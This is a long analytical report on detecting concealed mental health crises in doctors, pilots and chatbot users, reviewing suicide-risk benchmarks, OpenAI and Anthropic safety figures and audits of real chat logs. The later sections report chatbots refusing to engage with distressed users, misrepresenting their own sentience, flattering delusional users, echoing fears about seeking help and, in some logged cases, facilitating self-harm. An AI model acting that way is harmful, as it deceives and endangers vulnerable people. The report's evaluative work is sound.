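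High performers pose a special problem for such tests. In *A model for the cognitive assessment of physicians*, Del Bene, Howard and colleagues (2025) tested 190 healthy doctors aged 35 to 65. As a group, the doctors scored 0.5 to 1 standard deviation higher than average 45-year-olds in the general population. (About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) None of the doctors scored in the lowest 5%, the usual cutoff for a deficit.

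That cutoff lies 1.6 standard deviations below the general average. A doctor who started one standard deviation above average would have to fall by 2.6 to reach it, and so could lose a great deal of ability and still look normal. Adjusting scores for age, as clinics usually do, hides even more decline, because it lowers the standard as people get older. Del Bene and colleagues propose comparing doctors with other doctors. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results would be better still, provided the first test came before the decline began.

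The same reasoning applies to judging distress from someone's work or writing. A surgeon who goes from exceptional to good may have changed more than a colleague who was always average.

Cognitive tests are harder to fake than mood questionnaires, because people can't pretend to have a better memory than they do but can easily deny suicidal thoughts. The Yale results therefore support testing for cognitive decline but give little reason to think that compulsory screening would uncover a hidden psychological crisis.

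### The lawsuit over age

In 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, sued the hospital over the policy, alleging age and disability discrimination. A federal judge cleared the case for trial in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*).

Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial. The two sides agree that age is the single best indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be hard to detect. They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether the policy is too broad. The hospital argues that assessing older clinicians individually, without an age rule, would be impossible or highly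 impractical. A trial will have to settle whether the age of 70 is a legitimate stand-in for fitness to practice.

The hospital's weak point is whether patients benefited. In 2022 the EEOC told the court that the hospital had admitted having no evidence that they did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). Such evidence would be hard to get from one hospital, because only 18 clinicians were affected and their practice was restricted as soon as the results came in, so there would be few errors to compare.

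The suit has led several other organizations, including Hartford HealthCare, to pause or close their programs, according to KFF Health News, though the hospital has kept its own. Thomas Gallagher, a doctor and bioethicist who studies such programs, guesses that there were at most 200 of them among more than 6,000 US hospitals. He has a low opinion of the voluntary screening and peer reporting that most medical organizations recommend instead, because doctors hesitate to report colleagues and cognitive decline can damage self-awareness.

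Testing doctors of every age would avoid the charge of age discrimination, but it would cost far more and produce a higher share of false alarms, because so few doctors in their forties have a serious deficit. Some older doctors retire to avoid being tested. A few are presumably unsafe, but others may still be able to work well, in which case their patients lose a capable doctor unnecessarily.

### Peer support for European pilots

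The European Commission adopted Regulation (EU) 2018/1042 after the Germanwings crash. Since February 2021, the regulation has required European airlines to give all flight crew access to a confidential support program that does not punish those who use it. Instead of going to a medical examiner, pilots can talk to trained colleagues, who do not diagnose or treat anyone.

The regulation treats confidentiality as necessary for an effective program. Managers may learn how many pilots used the service, but not who they were. The main exception is an immediate danger to safety. A peer will normally first try to persuade the pilot to stop flying, and the program can alert others if the pilot refuses. Any workable program needs this exception, but it gives the pilots in the worst condition the most reason to fear being candid.

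Confidentiality also makes the programs hard to evaluate. An airline that doesn't know which pilots used the service cannot compare their later health with that of other pilots. Deliberate crashes are so rare that their absence doesn't show the programs work, and the number of calls shows only that some pilots trust the service enough to try it. A better measure would be whether fewer pilots hide their symptoms.

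The French pilots' survey gives a rough idea of how much concealment remained. More than a year after the requirement took effect, over a quarter of the pilots said they still hid psychological symptoms from their medical examiner, who could ground them. Access to a confidential colleague had clearly not made these pilots willing to tell the examiner. This doesn't show that peer support failed, because some of them may have talked to a peer, and there is no matching survey from before the rule.

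### Making it less costly to come forward

Licensing reform is meant to reduce the penalty health workers face for answering honestly about their health. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the undertreatment among health workers to intrusive questions from licensing and accreditation bodies. In 2018 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised its members to ask only about current impairment, or not to ask about health at all. Many state boards have since narrowed or removed their questions. The earlier comparison of states suggests that these changes will help only modestly.

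Hospitals can reduce the risk without waiting for the boards to act. Riverside made therapy part of its curriculum, which gave residents a reason to attend that did not imply they were ill. This protects residents who attend out of curiosity, or say they do, but it gives less protection to those who receive a diagnosis and are later asked a broad question about it.

In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory committee recommended a way for US pilots to disclose conditions they had hidden without being punished, looser rules on reporting talk therapy, and more peer support. Protection from punishment matters because a pilot who has already signed a false medical form may fear being punished for the lie more than losing their certificate.

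The agency has adopted some changes of this kind. In 2024 it began letting medical examiners issue certificates directly to some applicants with a history of milder anxiety or depression who no longer take medication, instead of deferring the decision. This shortens the wait for those applicants but does not help a pilot who is depressed now and needs medication.

The Mental Health in Aviation Act would require the agency to go further and revise its rules in light of the committee's recommendations. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2025, and the Senate passed its aviation mental health legislation a year later. The House version gave the agency up to two years after enactment to revise the rules, so a pilot hiding depression this winter would still have to decide whether to disclose it under the current rules.

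## Tests of whether AI models recognize indirect signs of crisis

Questionnaires and peer support work only if a person answers a question or asks for help. An AI deployer also has everything its users type for other reasons, which can contain four kinds of signal. The examples in the table are invented.

| Signal | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | A user writes that she wants to die | Many tests, on real posts and on single messages |
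| Indirect or coded statement | A laid-off manager writes that his family would do better without him | A few tests, mostly on text from language models |
| Harmless-looking request whose meaning depends on earlier messages | After weeks of hopeless messages, a user asks how to find a new home for her dog | Mostly developers' own tests, with simulated users |
| Change from the user's own past | A lawyer's sessions move from the afternoon to 4 a.m., and her tone flattens | A test on the text of Reddit posts; for hours and volume of use, only proposals |

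Some tests of these signals measure whether a model flags a message as a sign of danger, and others measure whether the chatbot's reply is safe and useful. A chatbot can reply sensibly to a despairing message even if no system flagged the user, and it can reply badly after a correct flag.

### Explicit statements

Recent models nearly always respond acceptably when a user states the danger plainly in one message. In late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published results from a test using single messages it had written. Its three newest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of messages with clear risk, and refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. The test also included ambiguous messages, some of which expressed distress indirectly, but Anthropic gave no separate score for the ambiguous messages.

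Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 99.3% of the model's replies to single messages that pose a potential risk did not help with the harm. The figure rises to 100% with the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts) that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude.ai. Not helping with the harm is a lower standard than giving good support.

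*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become safer when they stop refusing to talk about suicide. The researchers gave eight models 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model then checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically.

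Refusals came mainly from a few models. Phi-4-mini had the highest rate, declining in some way to engage with 21–28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Faults were much more widespread. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models.

The researchers then tried three remedies:

- **A label.** They told the models what kind of distress each post expressed. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Four of the eight models got significantly worse on these posts and none got significantly better. On another dataset, the label raised one model's rate of inaccurate information from 14% to 63%. Across the tests, such inaccuracies included irrelevant support services.
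- **Removing refusal directly.** In two models, they found a pattern of internal activity that contributes to refusing harmful requests, and suppressed it. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons. The replies also mentioned the risk of suicide less often.
- **A protocol.** They gave the models instructions, developed with clinicians, on acknowledging the disclosure, checking immediate safety and pointing to support. Faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the label, only 2–3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault.

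Passing a classifier's flag to the chatbot may therefore not help unless the deployer also tells the chatbot what to do next. The protocol's effect may be somewhat inflated, because the same research group developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, and the two probably have similar requirements. The study also used single posts, mostly from people who were open about their distress.

### Indirect statements

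Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built a set of 1,308 messages that convey suicidal thoughts without stating them. They made each message in four steps:

1. They chose a way of thinking that psychologists link to suicide risk, such as seeing any imperfect result as total failure.
2. They added a source of stress, such as unemployment, bereavement or perfectionism, and drew on themes from real Reddit posts.
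3. A language model turned these ingredients into a message with no direct mention of suicide.
4. Two people read the message, and it stayed in the set only if both saw suicidal ideation in it.

Eight models then replied to the messages, and GPT-4 graded the replies. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5. A reply counted as suitable only if it went beyond general reassurance and encouraged the person to seek support, so a model might have recognized the danger and still failed. The scores therefore don't quite establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that most models struggle to detect implicit suicidal ideation.

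The researchers also repeated the test with a hint that the person had been expressing "existential concerns". Harmful replies became less common in seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became less common in six. DeepSeek-R1's share of suitable replies fell from 61% to 34%. As in Goel's study, telling a model more about the user did not reliably improve its replies.

In a later study, *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) asked models to label 1,605 indirect messages from the same project and about 23,200 Reddit posts as suicidal or not. Half of the Reddit posts came from the suicide forum and half from a forum for teenagers. The models received one of three sets of instructions: to judge as a balanced expert, to demand strong evidence, or to flag anything that might be a sign.

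| Model and instructions | Indirect messages caught | Teenagers' posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5, strong evidence only | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, flag any sign | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strong evidence only | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, flag any sign | 98% | 54% |
| Song's combined system | 99% | 2% |

Song and colleagues did not report the last column, but it follows from their other scores and the even split of the Reddit posts.

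GPT-5's sensitivity almost doubled from 52% when the instructions changed, but it then flagged four in five ordinary posts by teenagers. If 2% of users were in crisis, only 2.4% of those flagged would be, so a flag would add almost no information. A sensitivity for indirect signs therefore means little without the matching specificity. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did well on both measures, so the clues in these messages can't be very hard to find. GPT-5's initial 52% seems to reflect how much evidence it required before flagging a message.

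The combined system sends easy posts to a small classifier and harder ones to a group of models that vote. Its excellent results came on an easy comparison, because teenagers' everyday posts rarely resemble despair. The set of indirect messages contains only suicidal ones. It has no similar messages from people who lost a job and feel like failures but have no thought of dying, and a classifier is most likely to flag these people by mistake.

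### Requests that depend on earlier messages

Someone who asks how to find a new home for a dog is usually moving or has developed an allergy. If that person has been sending hopeless messages for a week, the same question may be a sign of crisis and needs a different answer. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss that sign.

Developers use long conversations to test whether models recognize indirect signs of crisis, and models score much lower on these than on single messages. The table gives Anthropic's results. The figures for the 4-series models date from late 2025 and the others from September 2026.

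| Model | Single risky message | Long conversation | Long conversation with Claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |

Anthropic regularly updates its tests, so the drop from 86% to around 60% doesn't show that newer models are worse. The margins of error are also wide. Fable 5.1's 60% has a margin of 14 points either way, which suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. Anthropic did acknowledge some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, but said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and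 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.

For the 2026 tests, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. This rule explains part of the gap between results for single messages and for long conversations. If each reply had a 99% chance of being appropriate, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies would pass only 82% of the time. But the rule doesn't explain the whole gap. Reviewers who read Fable 5.1's conversations on various dangerous subjects found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set.

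A more lenient rule can make similar behavior look much better. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses simulated users and rates the user's danger and the chatbot's awareness of it at every turn. Under its scoring rule, a chatbot that missed seven of ten risky turns and half-recognized the other three could still count as having "partially recognized" the risk. Readers who compare headline scores from different tests need to know these rules.

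The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%. A hospital that builds its own assistant on Claude does not automatically get the instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, so the assistant its staff use might score closer to 60%. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards.

The reviewers also observed that Fable 5.1 was more likely than an earlier model to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, but that it sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help. If a pilot who is hiding his decline says that seeing a psychiatrist would ground him for months, his fear is reasonable, but a chatbot that simply confirms it gives him another reason to stay silent.

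Anthropic also tested whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles, as if the earlier replies were their own. Those replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes responded poorly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

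### Notes that carry risk from one chat to the next

The earlier warning may be in a separate chat that the model would not normally take into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system of "safety summaries" for this problem:

1. When a conversation contains something that could matter to a serious safety concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note.
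2. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
3. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest safer alternatives.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI says the notes do not serve as general memory or personalization. It also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation. The next table shows how much safe responses improved in OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases.

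| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI's post does not make clear whether these percentages are relative. If safe responses rose from 40% to 60% of cases, the gain would be 50% in relative terms but only 20 percentage points. Without the starting or final rates, nobody outside the company can tell how often ChatGPT still gets such cases wrong.

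Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as suicidal in the next chat. The scores cover only notes the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

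OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* has since reported that this model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from context instead of an explicit request, though the overview's summary gives no figure for the improvement.

Safety summaries should help most when someone confides in ChatGPT once and then returns to ordinary tasks, but they can't help someone who has never given ChatGPT anything to include in one.

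### Changes from a person's own past

A deployer could look for people who have not disclosed anything by comparing users with their own earlier behavior. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test. It covers 500 people who eventually posted in Reddit's suicide forum and 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum. For the first group, the model was given only what each person had written before that post, about ten posts on average. Two psychologists reviewed 150 of these histories and found no explicit suicidal content in 87%. The other 13% contained only vague or indirect distress.

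The best model reached an accuracy of 95.5%. Adding comments and posts by people in the user's online circle improved performance by about 10% on average over methods that used only the user's own history. These results suggest that ordinary posts can contain early signs of a crisis, at least among people who will soon disclose it. On average, users disclosed the crisis only a day and a half after their last post elsewhere.

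The method would do much worse on a real service. Half of the people in the study were cases. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95.5% and one user in 1,000 was about to disclose, only about 2% of the users it flagged would be about to disclose. The comparison group also made the task easier, because the model may partly have learned to pick out anyone who writes about mental health. The part of the method that drew on other people's posts would not transfer to a chatbot, where a user's conversations are normally private.

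Shimgekar and colleagues used the text of posts, not the hours or volume of use. A deployer could easily calculate from its own records whether a user's sessions had doubled in length or moved into the night. But no published study seems to have measured how often such a change precedes a crisis, or how often it follows a new baby, a deadline or travel across time zones. Monitoring hours of use as a sign of crisis is therefore still only a proposal.

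### When mania looks like productivity

Changes in how someone uses a chatbot could matter most for detecting mania, because its early signs can look like good work. A person who is becoming manic may sleep four hours and feel rested, think and talk faster, start several projects and feel unusually sure of all of them. In a chatbot's records, this might appear as longer sessions, later hours, more messages and several ambitious plans, but a startup founder in the week before a product launch could leave the same records.

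A chatbot may never see the details that distinguish the founder from a manic person. Unlike the founder, who feels the lack of sleep, a manic person feels little need for it. A manic person's plans may also multiply and grow grander, while the founder's usually stay connected to one another. Those grander plans may lead to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as resigning or spending the family's savings. A classifier trained to look for sadness or hopelessness would probably miss the manic person, as would a depression questionnaire.

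A chatbot can add to the danger by enthusiastically helping someone in this state write a resignation letter and a business plan. Anthropic has tested a related tendency, encouraging users' delusions, by having one model play out a troubling scenario with another over dozens of exchanges. Its late-2025 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. They did worse when they had to change course partway through real conversations from older models. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so the models may not have needed to change course every time. It attributes the low rates partly to a trade-off with warmth, since users can find frequent pushback excessive.

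OpenAI groups psychosis and mania together as one type of mental health emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an October 2025 update of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of cases in a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* shows a much smaller rise, from an already high 87% to 93%, for users who express an intent to harm themselves. A combined mental health score can't show how well a model handles mania alone, and a model could respond well to obvious delusions but miss mania in a user who just seems to be doing very well.

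### Simulated users who give too much away

Most tests of long conversations rely on simulated users, so their results depend on whether those users behave like real people in trouble. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, is unusual because its developers compared it with clinicians' judgments. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote profiles of ten users who varied in risk and openness. Three language models played each profile in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

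Three clinicians and a language model rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected its limits as an AI. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together, which may have raised both figures.

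The most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. In half of the conversations, the automated rater found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established this. For someone who drops hints and waits to see how the chatbot responds, a direct question may be the best opportunity to say more.

The simulated users were much less convincing at hiding things. Bentley and colleagues had instructed them to show low, moderate or high disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, and guessing would be right about a third of the time. When the clinicians disagreed with the level of danger specified in a profile, they tended to rate it lower. The automated rater agreed with the clinicians more closely when users were open, though the groups were small. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the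 test needs to simulate guarded users reliably, because these are the hardest cases to detect.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims a user might have, and tests nine chatbots with the resulting 30 simulated users. One aim is to play down symptoms and make continuing problems seem normal. Another is to get approval for a risky decision, which might suit a user with mania. The paper notes that these users are language models' approximations of patients.

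*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses a fixed script for the user's messages instead of having a model improvise them. The user discloses suicidal thoughts, turns down the chatbot's suggestion of help, asks to change the subject and then sends ten lines about medieval history. The script guarantees that the user doesn't return to the suicidal thoughts. This sequence resembles what a guarded person might do after saying more than they intended, though it still begins with a disclosure.

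### Articulate people who minimize

None of these tests centers on someone with a demanding job and a strong reason to seem well. Li's dataset comes closest in subject, since 7.8% of its messages, or about 100, involve perfectionism. But it includes a message only if two readers could see suicidal ideation in it. This rule helps make the labels reliable, but it excludes any message subtle enough for a reader to miss. Scripted conversations have a similar bias when their writers include clues for models to detect, because high scores then show that models can find clues included on purpose.

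Real people in crisis may leave no indirect signs. Song and colleagues cite a clinical study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations. If a surgeon writes "rough month, nothing a holiday won't fix" and then asks for help with a grant application, a model has almost no evidence of a crisis, because thousands of healthy surgeons could write the same sentence.

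A more relevant test would use matched pairs. Clinicians could write two versions of a fictional professional. Both would have the same job, workload and writing style, but only one would be in crisis and trying to hide it. Each would use a chatbot for several weeks of ordinary work. Models and clinicians would then try to tell them apart, and researchers would count false alarms as carefully as missed cases. Researchers could make the test more realistic by using old chat logs donated by people who have survived a hidden crisis, along with similar logs from people who were well.

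## What real chatbot conversations show about detection and false alarms

Only real conversations, not simulated ones, can show how often a crisis comes up in ordinary use and how many healthy people a classifier would flag by mistake. The companies that hold these conversations publish little. The main public evidence is estimates from OpenAI, chat logs that users shared after becoming delusional, and a company's audit of its own mental health chatbot.

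### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

In October 2025 the company published estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

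| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | – |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | – | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap because one user can show several signs. The 0.15% for suicidal planning leaves out anyone who only hinted at it.

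To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, reviewed them with outside experts and measured how often matching conversations occurred in real use. It did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system, but it warned that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It also said that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases.

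With signs this rare, false positives could make up much of the estimate. Suppose the system flagged 0.15% of users and had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The formula that corrects the pilots' depression scores also applies here:

true share = (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.06%

More than half of the flagged users would then be false positives. If the specificity were 99.99%, the true share would be about 0.16%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't say so.

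OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were in danger. OpenAI's scores for good replies therefore depend on judgments that clinicians disagreed about in roughly a quarter of cases. How much of their agreement could be due to chance depends on how many replies they approved. If each clinician approved half of the replies, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

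Some news coverage confused test scores with performance in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* states that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That number seems to come from a test in which GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and it cautioned that the error rates don't represent average use. For real conversations, it reported only an estimated 65% drop in substandard replies, without giving the starting rate.

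OpenAI does not appear to have updated the prevalence figures since then, but its user numbers have grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than 1 billion in August. At the same rates, 1 billion weekly users would include 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the rates may well have changed, since ChatGPT's users and its responses have both changed.

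OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, found that fewer than 2% of them used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters. This figure helps show how useful long sessions would be as a warning sign. If 2% of teenagers had such sessions and 0.15% were in crisis, only about one in 13 of those with long sessions would be in crisis, even if every teenager in crisis had one.

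### Chat logs from users who became delusional

Researchers and companies use language models to label chatbot messages because nobody can read millions of them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) checked some of these labels by hand. They collected the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their family's, and whose messages showed signs of delusion. Some believed they had made a scientific breakthrough such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

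The logs contained 391,562 messages. A version of Google's Gemini 3 scored each one for features such as delusional thinking, suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Two of the researchers then read every message that Gemini labeled as suicidal or violent.

| Label | Messages Gemini flagged | Messages the researchers confirmed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 81 | 69 | 85% |
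| Violent thoughts about others | 133 | 82 | 62% |

These values are probably higher than a company would get among its ordinary users, because everyone in the study had been in serious trouble and the researchers set a strict threshold for these labels to keep false positives low. The check also can't show how many suicidal messages Gemini missed, because the researchers read only a small sample of the messages it had not flagged. They went through many rounds of revision to help Gemini tell role-play from sincere statements. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any prevalence claim based on a language model's labels, which would include OpenAI's estimates if the company produced them that way.

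The users revealed their delusions to the chatbot. Gemini found delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, so a classifier would have plenty of text to analyze. The difficulty is telling a delusion from fiction, a religious belief or an eccentric theory. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many healthy users would trigger the same labels.

A company might find it easier to monitor its chatbot's messages than the user's. In these logs, the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. After a message in which it misrepresented its sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average. This is only a correlation, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may draw out such claims. But a company can act on these messages without deciding whether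 the user is ill, because a chatbot that tells an amateur he has overturned physics is probably wrong whether or not he is manic.

When users in the logs did express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. Most conversations in the logs were with GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 589 conversation histories from the logs of 18 such users, and found that the newer chatbots still showed behaviors associated with delusional spirals.

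### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The conversations were from September and December 2025, and the users had all agreed to share their data for research. The audit looked for suicidal thoughts and for self-injury without suicidal intent. Below, "risk" means either of these, though many of the users who showed it were probably not in crisis.

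Ash has two layers of protection that work separately:

- **The chatbot.** Slingshot trained it to recognize risk in conversation and provide crisis resources, such as the number of the 988 crisis line.
- **The classifier.** A fast model flags any message that might be a sign of risk, and a slower language model checks the flag. If the second model confirms it, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a human.

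For the audit, the researchers used another language model, which they called the judge, to label each conversation four times. When the judge found risk and the classifier had not, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings that counted as a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
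| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Of those, Ash had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. Another promised Ash they would contact someone but received no helpline number. The third told Ash that the urge to self-injure had passed, and had received crisis resources a week earlier.

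One conversation shows why the chatbot, Ash, caught cases that the classifier missed. A user had explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts, and colors showed the level of danger. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier missed these messages because they didn't explicitly mention suicide or self-harm, but Ash interpreted them correctly and provided crisis resources. It could do this only because the user had explained the code. Without that explanation, neither Ash nor the classifier would have had much evidence of the danger.

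The audit suggests that the classifier alone has a sensitivity of at most roughly 85% among the conversations that the judge flagged. It caught 456 of these and missed 80 that the psychologists confirmed. The 85% (456 out of 536) assumes that all 456 were true cases, but the psychologists did not check them, so the real figure could be lower.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. They define this rate as the share of confirmed cases in which the user received no crisis resources, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Excluding those conversations raises the rate to at least 0.56%, and counting only the 80 cases that psychologists confirmed raises it to 3.75%. All three rates are low, but the last best describes how often the chatbot failed when the classifier had already missed the risk.

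The table also shows how much work human review takes. The researchers tightened the threshold in December because September's false alarms were more than the clinicians could sustainably review, even though they had only 276 conversations to read. The change cut the workload by three-quarters and raised the share of reviewed conversations with confirmed risk from 16% to 51%. OpenAI has a similar problem on a far larger scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

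### Six true cases

The researchers drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They sampled at random because an audit of only the conversations the judge flagged can't find the ones it missed.

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found risk | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 5 | 589 | 594 |

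The judge's sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%. These results describe the judge used for the audit, not the classifier that protects users. Ash had given crisis resources in all six true cases.

Six cases are too few to establish the judge's sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge might miss almost half of all cases. If its true sensitivity were 80%, it would catch all six about a quarter of the time. To rule out a sensitivity below 90%, the researchers would have needed about 35 true cases, and the judge would have had to catch them all. With risk in 1% of conversations, clinicians would have had to read about 3,500 conversations to find that many.

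The same problem affects another of the paper's figures. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash failed to respond to risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But risk appeared in only about 1% of conversations, so a rate close to that limit could mean that Ash failed in a large share of those conversations.

Slingshot AI employs four of the paper's six authors and partly funded the research of a fifth. They disclose this, and they published the three failures and the wide interval, which count against the company's product. But they also chose the thresholds, the definition of failure and the denominator, and outsiders can't check the confidential transcripts. An independent team with access to the same conversations could settle most of these doubts.

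### What transcripts cannot show

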